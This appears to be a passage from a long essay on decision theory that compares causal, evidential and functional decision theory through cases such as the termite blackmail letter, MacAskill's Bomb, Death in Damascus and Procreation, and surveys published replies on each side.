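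The claim is less secure if the predictor can err. Suppose the predictor reads Eve's settled intention and errs only when Eve doesn't act on it. If Eve has settled on paying, she can infer from the letter that she has no termites. Refusing at the last moment would save her $1,000 and would not be evidence of termites, because the predictor would not have foreseen it. Paying therefore no longer passes the test. If she has settled on refusing, she has termites, and switching to paying would only lose her another $1,000, so refusing passes. The tickle defence gives the same result, provided that Eve can feel the intention that the predictor read.

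Yudkowsky and Soares grant in a footnote that both repairs can make EDT take two boxes in Newcomb's problem. They do so only if the predictor responds to something Eve can know before she acts, such as her intention. With such a predictor, the repairs also make her refuse the termite letter, but they would cost her the million in Newcomb's problem. An evidentialist who wants that million needs another answer to the letter.

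### Paying for worse information

Perfect predictors are rare, and an evidentialist may doubt how much we can learn from cases that involve them. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) offer a case without a perfect predictor. They think this case supports David Lewis's charge that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational" more strongly than XOR blackmail does.

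John's captors have privately tossed a fair coin and will torture him if it landed tails. In each of two rounds, a light flashes red or green. It is red 90% of the time if the coin landed tails and 10% of the time if it landed heads. Whenever John sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round. His captors then erase his memory of the round. He is certain that he would make the same choice every time he saw red, and he sees red now.

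If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% sure that he will be tortured. If he pays, he has to consider that this may be the second round and that he rigged the light himself in the first, in which case the light is no evidence of how the coin landed. In the version that Isaacs and Levinstein work out in full, his probability of torture if he pays is about 86.7%. Under EDT he pays the dollar, although the coin has already landed and paying only makes the light weaker evidence.

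The tickle defence does not apply, because the evidence comes from John's choice and not from any feeling that precedes it. Isaacs and Levinstein accept that a ratification requirement would plausibly change the verdict, but they are sceptical of such requirements, mainly because the requirements sometimes forbid every available act.

### What an evidentialist can reply

Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, disputes the word "ostrich". According to Isaacs and Levinstein, he would reserve it for a theory that recommends changing one's beliefs directly, for instance by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. They agree that EDT does not recommend the pill, but answer that John wastes his dollar whatever we call the mistake.

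Eve could instead point to the results. Among people who receive the termite letter, everyone who pays loses $1,000 and everyone who refuses loses $1,000,000. This comparison is accurate, but it leaves out the payers with termites, who never get a letter. If we count everybody, payers lose $990 more than refusers on average. Evidentialists insist on counting everybody in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers prefer to compare only people whose opaque box has the same contents, so it would be awkward for Eve to count only the people who receive a letter here.

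A third reply is that Eve may be a simulation run to predict what the real Eve will do. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, argues that whenever someone predicts us by simulating us, we can't be sure we aren't the simulation, and that this makes our reasoning "more updateless". The forum post *Thoughts on the Transparent Newcomb's Problem* goes further and suggests that such uncertainty would make both EDT and CDT updateless.

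Whether Eve then refuses depends on how she reasons about the possibility that she is a simulation. Suppose the predictor always runs one simulation of Eve reading the letter, and the simulated Eve cares only about the real one. An Eve then reads the letter whether or not there are termites, so she might conclude that reading it is no evidence about her house. Her probability of termites stays at 1% whatever she does, and she refuses. But she might instead give double weight to any possibility in which both the simulated and the real Eve read the letter. If she pays, those are the possibilities without termites, and her probability of termites is about 0.5%. If she refuses, they are the ones with termites, and it is about 2%. Her expected loss is then about $6,000 from paying and $19,800 from refusing, so she pays.

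The first way of reasoning follows from the Relevance Limiting Thesis, the thesis that learning where one is in the world should not by itself change one's beliefs about what the world is like. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, the general consensus is that this thesis is false. As in Stormy's case, the reply also fails if the predictor runs no simulation.

### Choosing a policy by its news

Eve's best option is to evaluate policies instead of acts. She asks how well off she should expect to be given that she is someone who pays on receiving such a letter, and given that she is someone who refuses, and she does not condition on the letter itself:

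E(V | POLICY = pay) = −$10,990

E(V | POLICY = refuse) = −$10,000

This version of EDT refuses to pay. If John chooses a policy before he sees any light, he keeps his dollar too, because his chance of torture is 50% under either policy. This version also refuses to pay in mechanical blackmail and, like Fiona, leaves the $1,000 behind when both boxes are transparent.

It resembles Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory (2010), under which, roughly, an agent does whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do at the start of her life. Ordinary Eve would have wanted to bind herself to refuse, and would have paid up to $990 for the chance.

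But an evidentialist who adopts the policy version gives up what makes EDT appealing, which is that it judges an act by what one should expect given everything one knows. Eve knows that the letter has come, but under the policy version, she has to choose as though she didn't.

Choosing a policy doesn't stop Eve from managing the news either, because a policy can also be news. Suppose that cautious people tend both to pay such letters and to treat their timber, so that 0.8% of payers have termites compared with 1% of refusers. The expected loss is then $8,992 for payers and $10,000 for refusers, so Eve adopts the policy of paying, even though paying doesn't protect her timber. The tickle defence may help her here, since she presumably knows whether she has treated her own house. Fiona doesn't need it, because her graph has no arrow from her output to the timber.

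## The bomb in the left box: choosing a certain loss

Fiona saves $1,000 by refusing to pay after the termite letter, whether or not she has termites. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill gives a case in which the agent knows, when she chooses, that following FDT will kill her.

The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. If the simulation took Right, the predictor put a bomb in Left; otherwise, she put nothing there. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note to the agent, the predictor explained that she expected her to take Right and had therefore put the bomb in Left.

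The agent is alone in the universe. She has a happy life, and she knows that she will never meet anyone again or face another predicted choice, so taking Left can't earn her a reputation or discourage future predictors.

Carl and Eve know the bomb is there, so they compare death with a loss of $100 and take Right. MacAskill says Fiona takes Left. If her decision function had output "Left", the simulation would have done so too, and she would have found the box empty and saved $100.

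### Guaranteed Payoffs

Guaranteed Payoffs is the principle that an agent who is certain what each act will yield should choose the act with the best outcome. It also rules out leaving the $1,000 in a transparent box. MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must respect it, because without uncertainty there are no probabilities to weigh.

Let D be how bad death is for the agent, in dollars. She is certain that Left yields −D and Right yields −$100, so she should take Right. If Fiona takes Left, she violates the principle.

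One could object that nobody should be completely certain of an empirical fact, so the principle never applies. MacAskill replies that on some views an agent should be certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that one could write a similar principle for agents who are almost certain. But if that principle simply told agents to take whichever act is almost certainly better, they would run small risks of disaster for trivial gains. To avoid this, it would have to weigh the remaining possibilities by their probability and how much is at stake. It would then amount to maximizing expected utility given everything one has observed, which Carl and Eve already do and Fiona does not.

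Anyone who thinks a selfish hitchhiker should pay the driver must reject Guaranteed Payoffs, since the hitchhiker is certain that paying will cost her $1,000 and gain her nothing. An AI alignment researcher who replied to *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?* complains that the principle rules out a wide class of desirable behaviour.

*FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) describes a case that supports this complaint. A thousand agents share one deterministic decision procedure and cannot communicate. Each knows her own serial number, from 1 to 1,000, and may pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1 million. Under the version of FDT that chooses policies, one of the best plans is for number 1 to volunteer and the rest to hold back. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say how the agents should settle on one of the thousand equally good plans.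 An agent who does not yet know her number can expect about $999,000 from this plan. But number 1 knows that nobody else will volunteer, so she is certain to lose $1 if she volunteers and nothing if she holds back. If she follows Guaranteed Payoffs, she holds back and nobody gets anything.

Bomb is harder for FDT's defenders than the volunteer's dilemma or the hitchhiker because nobody gets anything in return when Fiona burns. When Number 1 gives up a dollar, at least 999 real people get a million dollars each.

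### How bad death has to be

Whether Fiona takes Left depends on both D and the theory. Let e be the predictor's error rate, and suppose it predicts what Fiona would do if she saw the bomb and the note. As with the transparent boxes, Fiona chooses her output for that observation without holding the observation fixed.

If her output is "Left", the predictor almost always foresees it and leaves the box empty, and Fiona takes it for nothing. With probability e, the predictor errs and Fiona dies. Left is therefore worth

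−e × D

If her output is "Right", the predictor almost always plants the bomb and Fiona pays $100. With probability e, the predictor wrongly expects her to take Left, so Fiona finds Left empty and takes it for nothing. Right is worth

−(1 − e) × $100

When e is tiny, Fiona takes Left if e × D is less than about $100. MacAskill's predictor has an e of 10⁻²⁴, so she takes Left if D is below about $10²⁶, or a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

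Hardly anyone puts D that high. A person who would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death to save $100 puts D at $100 million or less. The table shows the results for less accurate predictors.

| Error rate | Fiona takes Left if D is below | Her choice if D is $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $9,900 | Right |
| 1 in 10,000 | About $1 million | Right |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About $100 million | Left |
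| 1 in a trillion trillion | About $10²⁶ | Left |

So FDT does not generally tell people to burn to death to save $100. If the predictor is only 99% accurate, as in Newcomb's problem, Fiona pays the fee. She would also pay it at any error rate if no sum of money could make up for even a tiny chance of death, but then she would have to refuse to cross a road to save $100. For any finite D, though, a critic can make the predictor accurate enough that Fiona takes Left.

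Fiona also needs extraordinary trust in the predictor. If D is $10 million, her output should be "Right" if she sees more than about one chance in 50,000 that the predictor tossed a coin to decide whether to plant the bomb. A real person who found such a note should have more doubt than that. Elias Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, agrees that someone in this position should seriously wonder whether she has gone crazy, but adds that the thought experiment rules out such doubt by fixing what she believes.

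### What the simulation saw

The anonymous reader to whom Soares explained the termite letter told MIRI that such problems need to be specified more fully. MacAskill's case leaves out what the simulated agent saw, and Wei Dai has pointed out that FDT's answer depends on that detail.

Suppose the simulated agent saw an empty Left box. She would have taken it, so the predictor should have predicted Left and planted no bomb. If the real agent sees a bomb anyway, the predictor has made a mistake, and her choice on seeing the bomb could not have affected the prediction. Fiona therefore takes Right, like Carl and Eve.

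They disagree only if the simulated agent saw the bomb and the note. The predictor must then show the simulation a note she has not yet decided to leave, much as the sender of the termite letter must imagine Fiona reading it before deciding whether to post it. Schmied removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left. He also drops the simulation as unnecessary and replaces the $100 fee with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up.

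### A loss that almost never happens

Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's critique, compares the agent to a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour and loses. The bet was still a good one. In his view, FDT should evaluate a choice by its expected utility under the agent's prior, the probabilities she had before she saw the bomb, so burning to death counts for only a trillion-trillionth of its full weight.

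MacAskill objects that priors can be out of date. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but you have since tasted both and prefer hummus. Your prior favors avocado, yet you should obviously take the hummus. Demski gives a good answer, which is that you can also use a prior to judge policies. Even before tasting either sandwich, you would have rated "take whichever I turn out to like" above "take avocado regardless". Fiona takes an umbrella when she sees rain for the same reason.

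The gambling comparison is weaker, because a gambler who has lost has nothing left to decide, whereas the agent can still take Right. She is more like a gambler who has seen the losing dice and can still walk away without paying. Demski would presumably reply that the odds were only that good for gamblers who do not walk away. This is true, but the hitchhiker's case raises the same problem, and anyone who thinks a selfish hitchhiker should keep her money will think this gambler should walk away.

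Calling the situation rare is also misleading. Only about one in a trillion trillion people who would take Left sees a bomb, but all but about one in a trillion trillion of those who would take Right see it. So an agent who has not yet decided can't reassure herself that such cases hardly ever happen, since that is true only if she is going to take Left.

If the predictor were infallible, nobody who would take Left could see the bomb. Fiona's defenders could then answer as Soares did about the termite letter, that her choice makes the bad situation impossible. But MacAskill's predictor can fail, so one Fiona in a trillion trillion sees the bomb, takes Left anyway and burns.

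Some defenders say that she changes the past by taking Left. In the LessWrong discussion of Schmied's post, another defender rejects the word "change". On this view, the bomb she sees stays where it is, and her decision only determines that her situation had a negligible probability all along. This description is more careful, but it does not help someone already in that situation.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog pressed the point in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, which was online by 30 June 2026. He argues that the rarity of the choice makes no difference, because the agent is certain what will happen if she takes Left. A defender can reply that the same reasoning would lead everyone to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where the million is also already in the box or not. That reply works against Carl but not against Eve, because she takes one box when she cannot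 see inside.

### The agent with the better policy

Fiona's defenders can also point to the results. Suppose D is $10 million, and a trillion trillion Fionas and the same number of Carls meet predictors like MacAskill's. About one Fiona dies, a loss of $10 million, while the Carls pay about $10²⁶ in total. Almost every Fiona ends up $100 better off than almost every Carl.

The critics accept these figures. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, part of an earlier exchange with a defender called Heighn, gives their usual answer, that a decision theory should identify which choices are rational, not which kind of agent to be. Bentham's Bulldog adds that among agents who actually see a bomb, those who follow CDT or EDT do better. As with the transparent boxes, the two sides disagree about whether a good disposition makes the resulting act rational.

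Bentham's Bulldog gives a second case that does not depend on a rare mistake. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor simulates you to find out whether, thirty years after waking, you would painfully cut off your own leg for no benefit. She is 99.9% accurate, and she wakes you only if she predicts that you would do this. You have now been awake for thirty years. Should you cut off your leg?

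Let W be the value of waking and L the cost of losing the leg. If Fiona's output is "cut", she can expect

0.999 × (W − L)

If it is "refuse", she wakes only when the predictor makes a mistake, and she can expect

0.001 × W

So she cuts off her leg as long as L is less than about 99.9% of W. Out of 1,000 Fionas, 999 wake up and later lose a leg. Her defenders can't reply that this is rare, because it happens to nearly everyone who follows their theory.

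But they have a better defence of the policy here. Each Fiona who loses her leg has had thirty years awake, and would almost certainly have stayed asleep if she were someone who refuses. This is the hitchhiker's problem with a leg in place of $1,000. The Fiona who burns gets nothing from being willing to take Left, because the predictor treated her as someone who would take Right. Losing the leg is easier to explain as a fair exchange than burning is, though harder to explain as a freak result.

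Fiona's defenders object to the words "for no benefit", because she benefits from having an algorithm that outputs "cut". Bentham's Bulldog replies that she is already awake when she picks up the knife, and that nothing she does now can make her more likely to have woken. Both descriptions are accurate. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* points out that in a similar case, an agent who would refuse but is lucky enough to be created anyway ends up with an extra leg.

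### The agent who may be the simulation

The simulation in MacAskill's case gives Fiona's defenders another argument for Left. If the simulated agent sees a bomb too, someone who sees one can't be sure she is real. If she is the simulation, taking Left harms nobody and saves the real agent $100.

As with mechanical blackmail, Carl can use this argument if he cares about the real Carl, and his choice depends on what he expects himself to do. If he expects both Carls to take Right, he expects both to see a bomb, so he should be about 50% sure that he is the simulation. With D at $10 million, Left is better only if he is more than 99.999% sure of that, so he takes Right.

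But suppose he expects both Carls to take Left. The real one then almost never sees a bomb, so a Carl who does see one is almost certainly the simulation. If the simulation took Right, the predictor would put a bomb in Left and the real Carl would take that box, so the simulation should take Left. CDT allows either box because each choice is justified if Carl expects it.

Wei Dai noticed that the argument fails if the agent cares only about herself and not about her copies. If she is the simulation, the simulation ends as soon as she chooses, so neither box matters to her. If she is real, taking Left will kill her. She should therefore take Right unless she is completely certain that she is simulated.

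Updateless decision theory, which Dai's own work started, cannot represent this kind of selfishness. It assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking which person in a history is "me", so an agent who follows it has to care about her copies too. Dai presumes the same is true of FDT. He sees this as a problem if the theory is meant for humans, who plausibly have such selfish values among others. It matters less for AI systems, since he sees no sense in giving them such values.

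One objection to Dai was that even this selfish agent, before opening her eyes, would want to bind herself to take Left. Dai agreed, but said she could reply that she had not bound herself and that Right was now the rational choice given her values. He did not know how to answer her without showing that her values were wrong.

Bentham's Bulldog rejects the simulation argument for two reasons. One is a stronger version of Dai's point about selfishness: decision theory generally assumes self-interested agents, and a simulated agent would care about its simulated self. This is too strong, because an agent can have any goals, including concern for a copy. But the simulation argument does work only for agents who have that concern.

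The other reason, which is less convincing, is that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious and that the agent knows she is. To predict her, the simulation has to follow her reasoning, including the step where she says "I am conscious, so I am real". If the simulation takes that step too, it will conclude that it should take Right, and the predictor will plant the bomb. If it doesn't, it isn't an accurate simulation of someone who reasons that way. The agent may know from the stipulation that she is real, but her output is still linked to the prediction, and that link is all Fiona uses.

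Fiona therefore doesn't need the simulation argument. The argument also doesn't apply to Schmied's version of the case, where the predictor may have worked from notes about the agent's character.

### Keeping faith with one's past self

Bentham's Bulldog attacks FDT's verdicts and complains that the theory is underspecified, a charge that jessicata (2026) develops in detail in *A cat-belling problem for FDT*. Bentham's Bulldog also claims that no academic decision theorist accepts FDT. The essay at first counted Levinstein, who co-wrote the theory's peer-reviewed statement, as a supporter, but a correction says that he is not one.

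Schmied sympathizes with FDT but thinks its defenders have made its choice in the bomb case harder to accept than necessary. Both sides grant that it can be beneficial to commit oneself in advance. Schmied therefore proposes a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who has made it takes Left out of loyalty to her past self. Schmied writes out her thoughts as she weeps, reaches for the other box and finds that she can't betray the person who made the commitment.

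On this account, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and "commitment theory" is about how to make our future selves act irrationally when that benefits us. A critic can therefore call Left irrational and still agree that it was worth becoming someone who would take it.

Schmied claims that his proposal gives the same recommendations as FDT, but whether it does depends on when the predictor made her forecast. Suppose Carl is deciding today whether to make the great commitment. Under CDT, he should bind himself only where doing so could affect a prediction. MacAskill's predictor is long dead and her forecast is fixed, so Carl has no causal reason to include it. His commitment would cover predictors who study him from today onwards, and he would still take Right. The trading system in Retro Blackmail declines to rewrite itself for the same reason.

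A commenter whom Schmied addresses as Eliezer, evidently Yudkowsky, makes this objection in general terms. He says that a CDT agent who makes a grand commitment becomes "Son-of-CDT", which differs from FDT and loses every race to commit first. Schmied answers that people hardly face this problem, because nobody has been predicting them in enough detail to distinguish someone who makes the commitment from someone who adopts FDT. That may be true of ordinary life, but the predictor in Bomb can make that distinction.

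If the commitment instead covers whatever it would have been good to settle before the forecast, as Schmied intends, the agent takes Left whenever Fiona does, and the reframing changes only the justification. Schmied thinks commitment theory does slightly better than FDT as many people understand it in one other case, counterfactual mugging with a coin whose result was determined in advance and could never have been different. An agent who follows commitment theory still pays, because she would have agreed to pay before she knew the result.

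The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schmied's newsletter, suggests that CDT is right about which act is rational and FDT is right about which decision algorithm is rational. In his view, Newcomb problems show that the rational algorithm doesn't always output the rational act. He compares this to the conflict in utilitarian ethics between judging single acts and judging rules. Yudkowsky rejects this description because, on his account, FDT takes the algorithm as fixed and compares its possible outputs rather than comparing algorithms.

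Wei Dai wants to keep the word "rational". He would rather look for an account on which we should always do what is rational than concede that we should sometimes force our future selves to be irrational. In *Decision theory and metaphysics*, Schmied presents the reframing as only the starting point of a series that goes on to defend the metaphysical claims he thinks the full theory needs.

Several of his readers said that they would not take Left, even if they had promised themselves they would. One was willing to pay a few hundred dollars to honour a past self's commitment, but not to burn to death for it, and accepted that he would probably end up cleaning glitter off his living room. The predictor would foresee this and plant the bomb. Someone who really is as loyal as the agent in Schmied's story may not sacrifice any utility by taking Left. If keeping faith is worth more to her than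 D, Left is the better box by her own values, and she can take it without violating Guaranteed Payoffs.

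## Death in Damascus and Procreation: which theory does better?

Fiona's defenders answer the bomb case by pointing out how well she does on average. Yudkowsky and Soares rest most of their argument for FDT on such results. They claim that FDT agents beat their rivals on "utility achieved", which is how much an agent should expect to get on average if she faced the same problem repeatedly. Death in Damascus is among their best evidence. Schwarz replies with a case called Procreation, in which following FDT makes for a miserable life.

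### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper made the story of Death in Damascus famous among philosophers. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, but Death finds him there and explains that the appointment was always for Aleppo.

In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, Death works from an appointment book of people, days and places. He predicts perfectly where each person will be, based on an earlier, detailed observation of the world. The agent values surviving at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs her $1,000.

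Fiona's output determines both where she goes and which city the book lists. She would die in either city, so she stays in Damascus and saves the $1,000.

Carl holds the book fixed when he compares his options. Let p be his probability that Death will be in Damascus. Staying is worth $1,000,000(1 − p), and fleeing is worth $1,000,000p − $1,000. But p depends on what he expects to do, because he knows Death predicts him perfectly. If he is 90% sure that he will stay, staying is worth $100,000 and fleeing $899,000, so he decides to flee. Once he expects to flee, he thinks Death will be in Aleppo and would rather stay. Gibbard and Harper call CDT "unstable" here, because any reason Carl has to expect that he will choose one option is a reason to choose the other.

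He could ride to Aleppo while still believing that he will stay, or keep changing his mind until Death arrives, or stop at an arbitrary point. James Joyce offers a more dignified way out, which Soares and Levinstein describe step by step. Carl treats his own calculations as evidence. When fleeing looks better, he becomes somewhat more confident that he will flee, and therefore that Death will be in Aleppo, and he calculates again. He stops when both options look equally good:

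$1,000,000(1 − p) = $1,000,000p − $1,000

This gives p = 0.5005, so Carl is 50.05% sure he will stay and 49.95% sure he will flee. Suppose he then picks a city with those probabilities, using a mental coin that he can't predict but Death can. He dies for certain, and just under half the time he also spends $1,000 on the journey.

### The coin that Death cannot predict

Losing $1,000 half the time is a minor problem compared with the one raised by a variant Arif Ahmed proposed in 2014. In it, somebody offers to sell the agent a truly random coin for $1. Death can predict whether she will buy it, but not how it will land. If she uses the coin to choose her city, she has an even chance of surviving.

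Carl refuses to buy it. The table compares the values he uses to choose, once he has settled at 50.05%, with what he would get on average.

| | Value in Carl's hypotheticals | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Staying | $499,500 | $0 |
| Fleeing | $499,500 | −$1,000 |
| Buying and tossing the coin | $499,499 | $499,499 |

(Yudkowsky and Soares give $500,500 for Carl's options without the coin, which is the same value if we count staying as a gain of $1,000 instead of fleeing as a loss.)

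Carl values the coin correctly. If he makes a mistake, it is in the other two rows, where he treats each city as though it gave him about an even chance of survival. He does this while believing that he will die if he goes without the coin. He refuses the coin even if he never settles on 50.05%, because at any other value of p one of the two cities looks better still.

Fiona uses the figures in the right-hand column, so she buys the coin. Eve buys it too, because buying it is good news for her. The case therefore counts against CDT but gives no reason to prefer FDT to EDT.

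### What a causalist can say

Gibbard and Harper accept the instability. On their view, in some situations whatever the agent does will turn out to have been the wrong act. If the man dies in Aleppo, for example, he would have lived had he stayed in Damascus.

Causalists also don't have to accept that Carl should toss a mental coin. Soares and Levinstein add that step, arguing that his beliefs about his own behaviour should match how often he does each thing. Joyce says that once Carl's beliefs have settled, he may do anything, including staying in Damascus and keeping his $1,000. Frank Arntzenius thinks CDT determines only what Carl should believe at that point, not which act is rational.

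In *Posts on: Decision Theory*, which summarizes his blog posts, Schwarz assumes that causalists should permit an act only if it maximizes expected utility on the supposition that the agent chooses it. Neither city passes this test. The agent should instead be in a stable state of indecision, one that she does not prefer to leave for any of her options. Schwarz admits that some problems have no such state and that he is not sure what to say about them.

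This deals with the instability, but not obviously with the coin. A causalist could defend Carl's refusal by saying that the book already names a city and that travelling to the other one would save him. A coin has only half a chance of sending him there, and since he can't tell which city is named, guessing seems as good as tossing. But Carl knows that his guesses always fail and that tosses succeed half the time. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even committed causalists would refuse the coin in real life. Schwarz says in his referee report that most causal decision theorists would not agree that CDT gets Ahmed's case wrong.

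In a footnote, Soares and Levinstein allow that some other version of CDT might buy the coin, so they add a case with smaller stakes, Death on Olympus. Surviving is worth $1,000, and travel between the two cities is free. The agent can also pay $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus, where anyone who dies gets a conversation with the gods worth $1,501. Dying on the mountain is therefore worth $500, surviving there is worth −$1, and dying in either city is worth nothing. Carl thinks he would do better in either city than on the mountain, wherever Death is, so he stays in a city and gets nothing. Fiona climbs and gets $500.

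Every standard version of CDT rules out the climb. But anyone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem already accepts that successful agents can be the ones who choose a dominated act, so the climb gives her no new reason to give up CDT. Ahmed's coin is harder for her, because refusing it does not dominate buying it. If Carl stays in Damascus and Death is there, the coin would have given him a chance of surviving.

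### Procreation

In his post on FDT, Schwarz imagines someone deciding whether to have a child. She knows having one would make her life miserable, but she would rather exist miserably than not at all. She has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not procreating, there is a significant chance she would not exist.

Suppose a good life is worth 10, a miserable life 6 and not existing 0. Let c be the probability Fiona assigns to her existence depending on FDT's answer to this question. If her output is "procreate", she exists and is miserable, which is worth 6. If it is "don't", she exists only with probability 1 − c, which is worth 10(1 − c). So she procreates if c is above 40%. Carl and Eve take their existence as given, so they compare 10 with 6, choose not to procreate and have good lives.

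One reader of Schwarz's blog argued in January 2019 that the story leads to a regress. If Fiona's father procreated because his own existence depended on the same decision, then his father must have done so for the same reason, and so on. The line must begin with an ancestor whose existence didn't depend on anyone using FDT. That ancestor had no reason to make himself miserable by having children, so he would have had none, and Fiona would not exist. James, who objected to Schwarz's one-dollar blackmail case, thought the story gives Fiona a reason to procreate but gives her father none.

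Schwarz told the first reader that he meant all his cases to be probabilistic, so nothing in them is impossible. He told James that Fiona only has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice. CDT and EDT handle that without any paradox. He would accept correction on FDT if someone showed him how to apply it properly.

The regress does not refute a probabilistic version. Suppose ten generations of a family have followed FDT, and each member is 90% sure that their parent faced the same choice. Nine of the ten are right. The founder is wrong, but he has the same beliefs as the others, so he too has a child. The line would end only if the founder knew he was the founder.

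It is less clear whether FDT does badly here. Among people who exist, Fionas have lives worth 6 and Carls have lives worth 10. A defender could answer that nine of the ten Fionas would otherwise never have been born. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's On Functional Decision Theory* accepts FDT's verdict for this reason, saying that "winning agents" procreate. But FDT gets a better average only if we include people who never exist and score them at zero. Schwarz wrote that he could not see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation, and his view seems reasonable.

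Schwarz later added links to two more cases in which CDT agents do better. The first is his restatement of an example from a reader who signed as D. On Monday, Alice gives Fred $20 for walking her dog. On Friday, she asks him to give back $9, and convinces him that she had decided how much to pay him by working out what FDT would recommend if she made this request. She would have paid him only $10 if FDT had recommended keeping the money, but it recommended returning the $9, which amused her so much that she paid the full $20. If Fred follows FDT, he compares the $11 he gets by returning the $9 with the $10 he would have got under a policy of keeping the money, so he returns the $9. If he follows CDT, he keeps the $20.

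Schwarz calls the other case "even more obvious". He evidently means Newcomb's Revenge, from his later post on binding, where the demon rewards people who would take both boxes in the original problem.

### What counts as doing better

The two sides can agree on all these figures and still disagree about which theory does better, because they compare different agents.

If we compare agents who see the same thing, such as the same blackmail letter, full box or bomb, CDT agents usually do better. Schwarz prefers a test of this kind, which compares the theories' results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the problems came about. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better on this test than selfish FDT agents, but admits he cannot prove that it is the right test.

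Death in Damascus is awkward for this test because Carl and Fiona hear the same words from Death and get the same offer of a coin, yet Fiona does better. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, they also see the same two boxes, and Fiona usually leaves with more money. A causalist can restore Carl's advantage in Newcomb's problem only by holding fixed the contents of the opaque box, which neither agent can see.

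If we instead compare whole populations of agents, starting before the predictions are made, FDT agents usually do better than CDT agents because they find more full boxes and get fewer blackmail letters. Schwarz grants that selfish FDT agents often do better on average in this comparison, but he doesn't think a population's average success shows which choices are rational.

If an engineer wants her agent to collect as much utility as possible over its lifetime, the best theory to install depends on which problems the agent will meet. If it will often meet people who predict its behavior and reward cooperation, FDT is attractive. If someone offers terrible options to every agent that runs FDT, she should install something else. Schwarz thinks we can't say whether Newcomb's problem or Newcomb's Revenge is more likely without knowing more about the world. One reader objected in April 2023 that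 people constantly decide whom to trust by judging character, which resembles Newcomb's problem, while vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz replied that these cases may look like Newcomb's problem only if we assume that people care about nothing except money or prison years.

He concedes that in a world like ours, purely selfish agents might do better over their lives with FDT, but he would still give an agent CDT and a concern for others. An engineer might also prefer updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT. *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* argues that in some simple games FDT, as the 2017 paper defines it, would not recommend committing to FDT in advance, so an FDT agent who saw such a game coming would switch to updateless decision theory. According to an update to the post, the argument may not apply to the version of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer.

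In *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, Bentham's Bulldog denies that the engineer's question belongs to decision theory. One commenter replied that anyone can win an argument by choosing the definitions.

James proposed settling the matter by treating each thought experiment as a unit test, a small program that checks whether a larger one works. The test takes a strategy as input and returns a score, and a decision theory passes if no strategy would have scored higher than the one it chose. He claimed that FDT passes every test and its rivals do not. Writing such tests would at least force people to state how often a blackmailer makes mistakes, but Schwarz pointed out that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing. Paying scores higher if the test starts when the letter arrives, but refusing may score higher if it starts before the blackmailer makes her prediction.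 On Schwarz's scoring, FDT fails every case in his post.

### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that FDT wins everywhere, since anyone can invent a problem in which a particular theory does badly. They imagine a rule that always picks the alphabetically first act. It does well if a predictor pays people for following it, but that doesn't show it is a good way to make decisions.

Yudkowsky and Soares therefore restrict their claim to what they call fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how she behaves in that problem. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor does not care how or why people one-box, as long as they do so predictably. A problem in which a predictor scanned Carl's brain and fined him for following CDT would be unfair, and the demon in Newcomb's Revenge makes that problem unfair too. Yudkowsky and Soares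 say that they have not managed to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival, but they admit that they have no formal criterion of fairness.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why a formal definition of fairness is hard to find. Suppose somebody has a copy of Fiona and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses, while Carl and Eve may win. Taken literally, the informal definition seems to allow this game, because it punishes people for what they do and not for their theory. Yudkowsky and Soares think the game is intuitively unfair to Fiona, and that we should compare her result with Carl's in a game where he has to act differently from a copy of himself. But they don't know a principled way to convert a problem for one theory into the matching problem for another.

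The footnote also suggests how to answer Procreation. A reader complained in January 2022 that Schwarz's comparison is unfair because the payoffs change with the agent's theory. A CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, while an FDT agent chooses between a bad life and no life. The father is in effect a copy of Fiona. Carl can have such a father and remain childless, because his choice has no connection to his father's. If Carl's father had followed CDT, Carl would probably not exist.

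Alice's request has the same structure, and the difference it makes is easy to calculate. The table shows how much Fred ends up with.

| | Alice predicts Fred's own choice | Alice works out what FDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Fred follows CDT | $10 | $20 |
| Fred follows FDT | $11 | $11 |

D insisted that Alice is fair by any normal definition, since she treats Fred the same way whichever theory he follows. That is true, but if Fred follows CDT, he gets his extra $10 because Alice expected somebody else's behaviour.

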